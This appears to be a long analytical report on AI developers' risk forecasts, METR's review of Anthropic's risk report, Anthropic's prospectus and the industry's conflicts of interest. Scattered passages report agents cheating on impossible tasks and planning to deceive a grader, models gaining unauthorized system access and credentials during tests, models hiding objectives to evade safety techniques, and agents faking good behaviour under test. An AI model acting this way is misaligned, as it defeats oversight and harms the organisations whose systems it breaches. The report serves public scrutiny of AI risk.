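OpenAI's low scores are good news, but they don't show that its agents would now behave well in a situation like July's, when the worst offenders worked for days on impossible tasks. At a rate of 0.8%, agents still cheat in about eight of every thousand runs, and Vaid's results suggest that those agents could influence others that can see their work.

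Measured rates can also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its tests, and treats the results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some cases. Every frontier model in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, according to The Decoder.

Most cheating does little harm. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents and rates 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people mostly post about failures that annoyed them, so the reports can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

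The small cases matter mainly if they predict worse ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that they do. InternetUA mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. OpenAI's research model seems to have done the same, first copying answers in training and later attacking another company.

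### An outsider checks Anthropic's own forecast

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, as of July, as low, up from "very low" in its previous rating. Developers often make such judgments about their own products, and outsiders can seldom check them, but METR has checked several of Anthropic's. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from two earlier models was low, partly because they were not very capable. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 with access to the unredacted text.

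On October 20, METR published its review of the misalignment section of the August report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that a higher risk would have been noticed.

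METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Private evidence moved METR closer to Anthropic's view of its research speed but further from its view of its monitoring, so giving outsiders access doesn't always make them agree with the company. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, discusses a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

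The review's agreement with Anthropic's forecast is evidence that the forecast was probably correct for the models of July 2026. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic knows how to keep the risk low, and it is not an endorsement of the company's safety methods.

### Why stronger agents are a different question

A simple model shows how much depends on METR's reason for agreeing. Let *t* be the chance that a model would try to do something catastrophic, *a* the chance that it would be able to if nobody stopped it, and *f* the chance that safeguards would then fail. If each chance takes the earlier ones as given:

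P(catastrophe) = *t* × *a* × *f*

Suppose nobody knows much about a model's aims or safeguards, so *t* and *f* are both 50%. If the model is too weak to do much harm and *a* is 0.1%, the risk is 0.025%. If a later model's aims and safeguards are no worse but *a* rises to 50%, the risk becomes 12.5%, which is 500 times as high. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why limited capability is a good reason for calm only while it lasts, which may not be long given the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

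To stay safe after that, developers would need good evidence that *t* or *f* is very small, which ordinary testing can't easily provide. If an agent behaves well in all of *N* independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at the 95% confidence level. A developer would therefore need about three million clean runs to show that a disastrous act happens in fewer than one in a million. Even then, the result would hold only if the tests resembled real use and the agent behaved the same way in both. Takeover theorists doubt the second condition most, since they expect a power-seeking agent to fake good behavior during tests.

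The danger could grow even if the cheating rate stayed constant. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that do more harm and are harder to detect.

The July attack was fairly easy to detect, at least in hindsight, because the agents wrote down their plans, including plans to deceive the grader, and investigators could read them. If Pachocki is right that this kind of monitoring is becoming less effective, METR could have much less to read after a similar attack by a later model.

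None of this shows that stronger agents will escape control. Gray Swan's results suggest that developers can greatly reduce a known fault, and they may be able to do the same with new faults if capabilities rise gradually. But a model that had learned to cheat only where nobody could detect it would get a low score too, so developers also need to know why a model cheats less.

METR could not answer that kind of question about the July agents because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. METR now wants companies to log such incidents and to open the most serious ones to an investigation of the agents' underlying motives. Those motives matter more for predicting what more capable agents will do than the number of agents or servers involved.

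## How developers' interests can bend their forecasts

METR could compare Anthropic's August forecast with private evidence. Readers of most developers' forecasts have only the forecast and what they know about the company's interests. A developer can gain by exaggerating AI's power or dangers, or by understating the dangers, depending on the audience.

### What each audience wants to hear

Investors, recruits and customers like forecasts of early dates and large benefits. Barfield (2025) points out in *Startups and academics clash* that such forecasts help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. The date matters because an investor who wants a return of 15% a year would pay up to $756 billion now for a trillion dollars in 2028, but only about $70 billion for a trillion dollars in 2045.

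A developer can also bring forward the date of AGI by changing its definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The essay *AGI Hype* contrasts this definition with a later OpenAI description of systems that perform about as well as people across a broad range of tasks. A company could announce AGI years earlier under the second definition without saying anything false.

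Warning that AI is dangerous can also help developers sell it. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, parodies the companies' message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". A model that could break into any bank sounds as if it could also protect one, so this kind of warning mostly inflates forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

*AGI Hype* adds that warnings about AGI can distract lawmakers from regulating ordinary AI. If lawmakers prepare for AGI and it never comes, companies can sell ordinary AI with few rules on copyright, transparency or market power. If lawmakers regulate ordinary AI instead, companies lose some of that freedom. If AGI does arrive, the effect on the industry is unclear either way. The essay concludes that talking about AGI is the industry's best strategy. But that reasoning applies best to a company that privately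 doubts its own forecasts, since a company that expects AGI in two years mostly faces the cases where the effect is unclear. A reader of the essay objected that if AGI is near, people need policies for it whatever the forecasters' motives.

Other audiences reward developers for sounding reassuring. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei in October to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary". Customers and courts care most about products already on sale, so a developer has the strongest reason to play down the faults of its current models. Curi reports that Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about them on October 8 and published an account on a Friday evening. One official accused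 it of "hiding the ball". Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews, which could also explain the delay.

The same company could therefore exaggerate what AI will do in 2029 and understate what its model did last week. Each interest would leave different evidence:

| What the developer wants | How its forecasts would bend | What would reveal it |
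|---|---|---|
| Investors, recruits and customers | Dates too early, benefits too large | Internal plans assume later dates than public statements do |
| A reputation for powerful technology | Future capabilities too great | Warnings accompany product launches but contain no test results |
| Rules that burden rivals | Dangers from rivals' models too great | The company drops its support once a rule would cost it more than its rivals |
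| Less attention to present harms | Distant harms too prominent | It asks for rules on AGI while lobbying against rules on today's products |
| No new rules, lawsuits or lost customers | Harm from current models too small | Internal risk reports are graver than public ones, or incidents come out late |

### How honest people produce biased forecasts

Of the ways developers' interests can bend their forecasts, only deliberate exaggeration requires anyone to lie. For example, an executive might privately expect AGI in 2035 but tell investors to expect it in 2029. Internal emails or planning documents could expose the lie.

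Comparing developers' private and public forecasts would not expose motivated reasoning, in which people accept welcome evidence easily and look hard for flaws in unwelcome evidence. Suppose a researcher with valuable shares reads one study suggesting rapid progress and another suggesting a slowdown. If she checks the methods of only the second, her forecast will be too early, and she will give the same date to her family as to the press. To detect this, someone would have to check whether people's forecasts change when their financial interests do.

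The AI industry tends to attract optimists, which can bias a company's forecasts even if everyone in it reasons perfectly well. This may partly explain the views of Anthropic's staff. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a research program on AI's future at Cambridge University, suggested to Barfield that it may also explain the gap between academics and company heads. The effect can be large. Suppose researchers' honest estimates of when AGI will arrive follow a bell curve centered on 2040, with a standard deviation of five years. If only the 10% with the earliest estimates join developers, the average forecast inside the companies will be about 2031.

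Universities may select for the opposite view. Barfield cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Because of selection, agreement among a thousand employees is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people chosen at random. Selection doesn't show which group is right, though, since the people who joined developers may have been the first to understand the evidence.

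Journalists and social media users then choose which forecasts to repeat. "As early as 2026" makes a better headline when shortened to "2026". In January, Amodei complained that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top of the AI debate, often through sensational social media accounts. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, quotes the complaint with approval. The complaint is one executive's impression, but readers can check particular cases by comparing the headline with the full interview. For example, Hinton's "kind of 50-50" ended up in a list of extinction estimates, which the full interview would not support.

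### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He has since given several reasons for the accusation, and critics with quite different politics have added others.

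The simplest argument concerns cost. Responding to Amodei's November essay, Sacks wrote that the proposed requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Suppose that tests and audits cost any company $20 million a year. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*), would pay about 0.03% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would pay 40%.

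Sacks also objects to developers coordinating at all. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei wants the government to help developers discuss a slower pace lawfully. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the law had to be relaxed "so you can form a cartel". He would rely on market pressure and on product liability, under which a company pays more when its products do more damage.

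The third reason is that the people who would check developers may have financial ties to them. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that people with money in Anthropic also finance the movement to regulate it. Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, supports AI safety groups through the fund that directs his giving, and Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, is a major donor to the same cause. An agency that licensed AI models might therefore take advice from nonprofits with ties to a company it was licensing. The column's claims need careful checking, because Erick Erickson, its author, says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it, and it wrongly names Moskovitz as the leader of Anthropic's first big funding round, which Tallinn led.

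Karpf's case is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on bad faith. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but he finds that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and he expects Amodei to revise them if they get in the company's way. He is particularly doubtful about evaluators inside companies. Supervisors can work inside a bank because the government requires the bank to admit them, but a developer that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen.

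Amodei answered the general charge in a post on X in August, a month before Karpf wrote, saying that Anthropic tries very hard to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. California's SB 53, a law Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. With that exemption, the start-up in the example above would pay nothing, and a company just over the threshold would pay 4%. Frazier notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them in practice. Large customers might, for instance, demand the same tests from every supplier.

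In November, Amodei also addressed part of Karpf's objection by asking Congress to make evaluators compulsory. This would stop a company from dismissing them, but it wouldn't settle who pays them.

Whether a speed limit helps Anthropic depends on whom it covers. Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. According to Erickson's column, the best closed models are about four months ahead of Meta's open ones. If the wait applied only to the leaders, they could lose half or more of that lead, but if it also applied to Meta, it would help preserve the lead. Amodei says Anthropic would prefer not to restrict companies that are catching up, and readers can check any bill it supports against that statement.

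Anthropic's recent lobbying gives Karpf's suspicion some support. Curi reports that in October the company proposed a bill that would override state AI laws, although it had broadly opposed overriding them. One of its policy officials later retreated from parts of the bill, according to Curi. Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless strict federal rules replace them. This is coherent, but the reversal did not inspire confidence in Washington.

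Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates how much rules damage competition. Restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, though it is less reassuring about an industry in which only a few companies can afford to train the best models.

Regulatory capture would also do little to show whether the danger is real. Companies that make fire doors profit from strict building codes, but fire is still a real danger. Sacks and Karpf give good reasons to examine Anthropic's proposed rules closely, but weaker reasons to reject its forecasts of harm.

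### Fears older than the products

Some leaders of AI companies warned about the danger before they had AI to sell, which suggests that they didn't invent it as marketing. In February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk was also warning about AI long before he started xAI. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, share the fear though they have no leading AI company to promote.

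Most of the technology industry has not used the danger of AI to sell it. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Nadella said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's market value grew about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, so making money from AI did not require frightening people.

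Developers' lobbying also suggests that their interests can influence their forecasts. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on large models. Amodei says Anthropic was "ambivalent" about it. He also says that early this year most of the industry was still trying to override all state regulation of AI.

This is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot to spread fear, but weaker evidence about any one company. Altman's early warnings may have helped OpenAI, which began as a safety project, attract donors and researchers. A company can also oppose a strict bill while wanting a convenient one. Curi reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator and computer scientist, calls OpenAI's proposals vague and says the company ultimately wants to stop states from regulating it. OpenAI replies that it has worked with both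 parties and with state governments.

Altman's emphasis has also changed. In November 2023 he said that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and the only downside he named in a September 2024 essay was disruption to jobs. By then he had investors and regulators to consider, but he had also seen that chatbots were fairly easy to steer. He renewed his warnings in 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, so they are easier to attribute to evidence. But OpenAI also had new rules to influence then, so the timing doesn't establish his motives.

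Developers may not act even on sincere fears. In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* (2026) noted that none of the leaders who endorsed a slower pace had named a model they would delay. Anthropic has since delayed one, and what a developer gives up through such a delay is better evidence of its beliefs than another essay.

### What money does to drug trials

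The bias in developers' forecasts is hard to measure because companies rarely predict the same event under the same definition. Comparisons are easier in medicine, where several groups often test the same drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares psychiatric drug trials that had different funders.

The drug company Wyeth paid for 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across many antidepressants and antipsychotics, Oostrom found that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35. All these trials were double-blind, so neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew who was taking which drug.

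Most of the difference came from which trials were published, and it shrank considerably when Oostrom added unpublished trials. She found no sign that sponsors had chosen doses, patients or trial lengths that favored their drugs, although they may have done so in ways she couldn't observe.

A simple calculation shows how honest trials can add up to a misleading record. Suppose two drugs work equally well, and chance alone makes the results of individual trials vary around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation *σ*. If a company publishes only the trials that its drug wins, then:

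average published advantage = *σ* × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8*σ*

With *σ* at 0.2, the drug appears 0.16 standard deviations better than its equal. No researcher has altered a single result.

Other evidence, from medical research, suggests that the problem is common but not universal. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed comparisons of drug and device studies with different funders. Industry-sponsored studies reported favorable results about 27% more often than studies with other funding, and standard checks for bias could not explain the gap. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. That raw difference doesn't isolate the effect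 of funding, because companies may choose to test better drugs.

*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports an exception in animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol. Yet the industry-sponsored studies more often drew conclusions that favored the statin (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 others). A company may want accurate animal data because a false success could lead it into an expensive human trial. An AI developer likewise needs accurate internal forecasts to decide how many chips to buy, whatever it tells the public.

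Forecasts are judgments, however, so experts who give advice are a closer comparison. According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, studies of medical guidelines have found that authors with conflicts of interest make favorable recommendations 1.26 times as often as those without. The 95% interval runs from 0.93 to 1.69, which includes 1, so there may be no effect.

Investment-bank analysts are a closer parallel to AI developers, because they predict how well companies will do. When a bank helps a company sell its first shares, the bank's analysts have a reason to recommend those shares. The finance scholars Roni Michaely and Kent Womack examined this conflict in a 1999 study of newly listed American companies. In the month after analysts could first comment, those at the lead bank issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. The stocks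 that the lead banks' analysts recommended later performed worse than those recommended by unaffiliated analysts, and investors did not fully allow for the bias.

None of these numbers can be used to discount an AI forecast. Sponsored trials exaggerate the benefits of antidepressants, but that is no reason to cut Amodei's estimate of catastrophe by a third. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look better, whereas a developer may want a risk to look larger or smaller. Trials also produce results within months or years, and share prices do so within days, but nobody can yet compare rival predictions about superintelligence with the outcome.

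The closest parallel with drug research is selective publication. Developers choose which internal tests to publish, much as drug companies choose which trials to publish, so the published results could mislead even if each one is honest. Medicine's main remedy was preregistration, in which researchers announce a trial before they know its result. Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect after leading medical journals began to require preregistration in 2005. Developers could do the same by announcing their safety tests and predicted scores before training a model, then publishing every result.

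### The same test for everyone

A reader who asks how Anthropic gains from its forecasts should ask the same about its rivals. Each leading developer's position suits its business in some way, and each has at least one feature that its business doesn't easily explain:

| Developer | Public position | How it could help the company | What self-interest explains less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI may soon be catastrophic, so the law should require tests and a slower pace | Warnings advertise Claude, and tests burden smaller rivals more | The warnings anger officials, and a limit on leaders alone would help rivals |
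| OpenAI | Superintelligence is near, and developers should limit it together | Early dates attract investors, and shared limits would bind competitors | Altman voiced the fear before OpenAI existed |
| Google DeepMind | AGI is a few years away, and an industry body should set standards | A large company could afford the fees and influence the standards | The body would also test Google's models |
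| Meta | Every company should set its own pace | Meta can continue while others slow down | Zuckerberg dismissed takeover fears years before the present race |
| SpaceX | Amodei is right about slowing down | A slowdown gives a developer that is behind time to catch up | Musk's warnings are older than xAI |

Critics have interests as well. Gizmodo notes that Sacks is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, and rules on AI could make such investments less profitable. Gavin Baker, who blames Amodei for turning the public against AI, is also an investor. Huang's company sells chips. Politicians can gain from attacking the industry, and Senator Chris Murphy told Curi that Democrats should make the industry's political spending an issue.

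People who don't own AI companies also have interests that can bend their forecasts. Campaigners raise money more easily when a disaster seems close. Academics who expect slow progress may be defending methods they have spent their careers on. Some of them have books to sell, and so do Yudkowsky and Soares. Forecasters get more attention for a dramatic revision than for leaving a date unchanged. METR depends on developers for access, which gives it a reason to be tactful, although its October review of Anthropic was unflattering.

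Some of these interests come from belonging to a movement rather than from money. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares MIRI's *The Problem* with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms. It argues that all three schools of thought treat AI's course as largely fixed, which makes some policies seem pointless before anyone has examined them. It covers only one text from each school, so it can't show how widely their members share that view. But a campaigner who has spent ten years predicting that AI will cause human extinction, or denying that it will, would find it hard to change sides.

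## What developers tell investors, and what they do at a cost

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document in which a company tells investors what they would be buying and what could go wrong. Amodei had warned about AI for years in essays and interviews, but people who bought the shares could sue over anything misleading in the prospectus. Investors were still eager. In *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, Ingram (2026) reports that Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70–78, and calls the sale the largest initial public offering in history. Trading began on November 19.

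### What a false forecast costs in court

An American company's liability for a misleading statement depends partly on where the statement appears. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the prospectus contained an important falsehood or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Shareholders misled by an executive's essay generally have to prove that the executive lied or was reckless.

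The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies' forecasts extra protection from investor lawsuits. This "safe harbor" applies if meaningful warnings accompany the forecast, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic's prospectus did not qualify. The company still had other defenses, since courts can reject a claim if the prospectus gave specific warnings alongside the forecast. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead investors if the company hides important facts about its basis.

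Courts also reject claims about "puffery", meaning optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. When shareholders sued Tesla over what Musk and the company had said about self-driving cars, its lawyers called some of the statements "corporate puffery". A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in September 2024, partly because the safe harbor covered statements about the future. Car buyers have got further by suing over a claim about the present, Tesla's 2016 announcement that its new cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. In August 2025 another California judge let buyers sue over this as a group.

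A lawyer drafting a prospectus therefore has good reason to be exact about the past and vague about the future. Warnings seldom lead to lawsuits and often help to defeat them. But a warning can mislead if the harm has already happened. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as only a possibility when it had already occurred. A company's admissions in a prospectus are thus usually better evidence than its warnings.

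### The same danger in two documents

Anthropic writes in its prospectus that concerns have been raised "both within our organization" and outside it that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, had been much blunter in September, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The State of AI. He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

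Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains about this change of tone. He notes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it plays down the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

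The prospectus differs from Amodei's public statements on other subjects too:

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What Amodei has said elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Some people are concerned about existential risks | A 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong |
| Medicine | AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" | AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years |
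| Self-improving AI | Anthropic will lose to rivals without it, in Mowshowitz's summary | The law should prevent full recursive self-improvement |
| Slowing down | The whole industry has to do it together, in Mowshowitz's summary | Anthropic has delayed a training run without waiting for others |

In the first two rows, a number or a date has disappeared. The legal incentives could explain this even if Amodei's beliefs haven't changed. A prediction of cures by 2036 could embarrass the company in court, but the phrase "within reach" probably couldn't.

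The difference over self-improving AI is harder to explain as caution. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called recursive self-improvement "closing the loop" and warned that full recursive self-improvement might make a loss of control more likely. According to Mowshowitz, closing the loop is the core business plan in the prospectus. So Anthropic is asking investors to fund automated AI research, which Amodei is asking Congress to limit.

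The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants to automate most of its research, keep people in charge, and have a law stop every developer from going further. Without such a law, the argument that Anthropic must automate its research or lose to competitors would apply equally to removing people from control.

Anthropic amended the filing on November 2. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports two important additions. Anthropic told investors that its research had sped up substantially in the past without the company noticing in time, and that this could happen again. It also said it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic progress caused by AI, based on internal measurements and what it expected of its next models. It had concluded that no existing model had crossed that threshold, though it was still assessing the data. It did not intend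 to let Claude design frontier models without effective human supervision, and was considering changing its safety rules to guarantee that supervision.

Ifeng mentions the sceptical view that a prospectus is also an advertisement, and that a company might want investors to think it is about to build self-improving AI. That could explain the forecast about the next models, but not the admission that Anthropic failed to notice its own acceleration, which makes the company look less in control of its work. Within days, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, so the forecast was broadly in line with outside evidence.

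### Ninety pages of warnings

The prospectus could instead make AI sound more dangerous than Anthropic believes it is, because lawyers include everything that could go wrong. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

The length of a company's risk section is, alone, weak evidence of how dangerous its technology is. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, and quantum computers are not generally seen as a threat to human survival.

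Both readings could be correct. Lawyers would want a prospectus to mention extinction, to protect the company, but in bland language that protects the share price. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a similar passage, in which Anthropic warns that "no single insurer" might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is probably true, but the company would have had reason to include it whether it thought such an incident likely or extremely unlikely.

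Anthropic's admissions are more informative. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed system settings. It also reached someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

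Anthropic also told investors, in a document that carries legal liability, that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behavior could undermine that work. Some models have become better at getting around safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic says its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". This closely matches what Pachocki wrote about monitoring at OpenAI, a rival company.

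The warnings don't seem to have put investors off, since they paid more than Anthropic had planned to ask. Nobody knows what they would have paid without the warnings. But if warnings protect a company in court and cost it little in the market, they are little evidence of what the company believes, even in a prospectus.

### What the computing contracts reveal

Developers' spending on computing power is much harder to fake than what they tell investors. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years, including about $115 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $45 billion with Microsoft. Mills gives a total of $750 billion and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. The totals probably differ because they include different contracts.

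A company that privately expected AI progress to stall would not sign contracts like these, but the contracts support a much weaker forecast than Amodei's. Spread evenly, $530 billion comes to $53–66 billion a year. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu. To keep computing at that share, it would need revenue of about $110–140 billion a year, or roughly 1.6 to 2.1 times its rate in the third quarter. If the total is $800 billion over the same period, Anthropic would need about 2.5 to 3.1 times that rate.

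Mowshowitz reports that revenue grew 45% in the third quarter alone, which he calls disappointing. Two more such quarters would roughly double revenue. So the contracts show that Anthropic expects many more customers, but not that it expects a "country of geniuses" within a year or two. Gaining those customers is quite possible even if agents remain ordinary tools.

These agreements also make slowing down more expensive. Mills reports that some require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could put Anthropic in default on others. A company that thought it might have to stop for several years would avoid contracts like that if it could. Anthropic could afford a short delay, however. It has about $131 billion in cash, which would cover more than a year of payments even at the highest of these totals, and its existing models would keep earning money in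 the meantime.

### What a disbeliever would have done

An act is good evidence of a belief only if someone without the belief would probably have acted differently. Several of the acts developers cite do not easily pass this test.

OpenAI gave up a chance to raise a great deal of money from the public, at least for now, when it decided not to sell shares in 2026. On September 10, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how OpenAI's lawyers would describe human extinction in its offering documents. Two days later, Altman said there would be no sale this year because the company had too much safety work to do. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the business of AI, says observers now expect the sale next year.

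But waiting spared OpenAI from publishing its accounts, describing the Hugging Face attack in a document that investors could sue over, and competing with Anthropic for the same investors' money. A company that cared nothing about safety might have waited for these reasons too. Altman's explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI listed the safety work it had to finish and refused to sell shares until outside evaluators confirmed it was done.

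Anthropic's invitation to evaluators is better evidence. Amodei says they have begun work inside the company. Outsiders with access can publish embarrassing findings, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report six days before the company filed its prospectus. A company that wanted evaluators only for publicity would be unlikely to have chosen that week for a critical review. Anthropic kept some control, though, because it could redact sensitive evidence and no law required it to let the evaluators stay.

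Political spending is weaker evidence of what developers expect from AI. It shows which rules donors want, but they could want them out of fear, self-interest or both. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. At its third-quarter rate, the company takes in that much in under three hours. Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict state rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

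Anthropic did something much costlier when it refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose. According to Nolan, it would not accept mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warns investors that customers may delay or cancel purchases however the case ends.

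A company interested only in profit would probably have signed, so the refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up money for a principle. It is only weak evidence for their forecasts, because someone who thought superintelligence was 50 years away could object to mass surveillance just as much.

### What employees stand to lose

Employees' actions can reveal beliefs that their company would prefer not to publicize. The 1,224 AI workers who signed the July letter on pacing did so weeks before Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea, so they could not be sure their employers would approve. Many also hold shares that a slowdown might make less valuable. They would have had little reason to sign if they thought the danger was imaginary.

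Each signer still risked fairly little. More than a thousand people signed, so no company could easily punish them all, and they asked for tools to slow development, not for an immediate slowdown. The letter is good evidence that the fear is sincere and fairly common among the people building AI, but we can't tell from it how common, because it leaves out anyone who read it and disagreed.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, probably gave up more, since he left a well-paid job about ten weeks before the company went public. His case also shows why a public interview is weaker evidence than an act. Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) recounts in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei replied that Coxon had not been talking mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately.

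On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer thought the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

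An employee who discusses secret models with a reporter risks being fired, which is a reason to take the fear seriously. But rumors of a frighteningly powerful model can also raise a company's value, so the report is better evidence about morale than about how dangerous the models are. If many employees really think the models are too dangerous, the companies should find it hard to continue as before.

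### Sacks's challenge after eleven weeks

On September 12 Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in October that it would admit evaluators on its own but do the rest only together with the industry. Five weeks later it went further than it had told investors it would.

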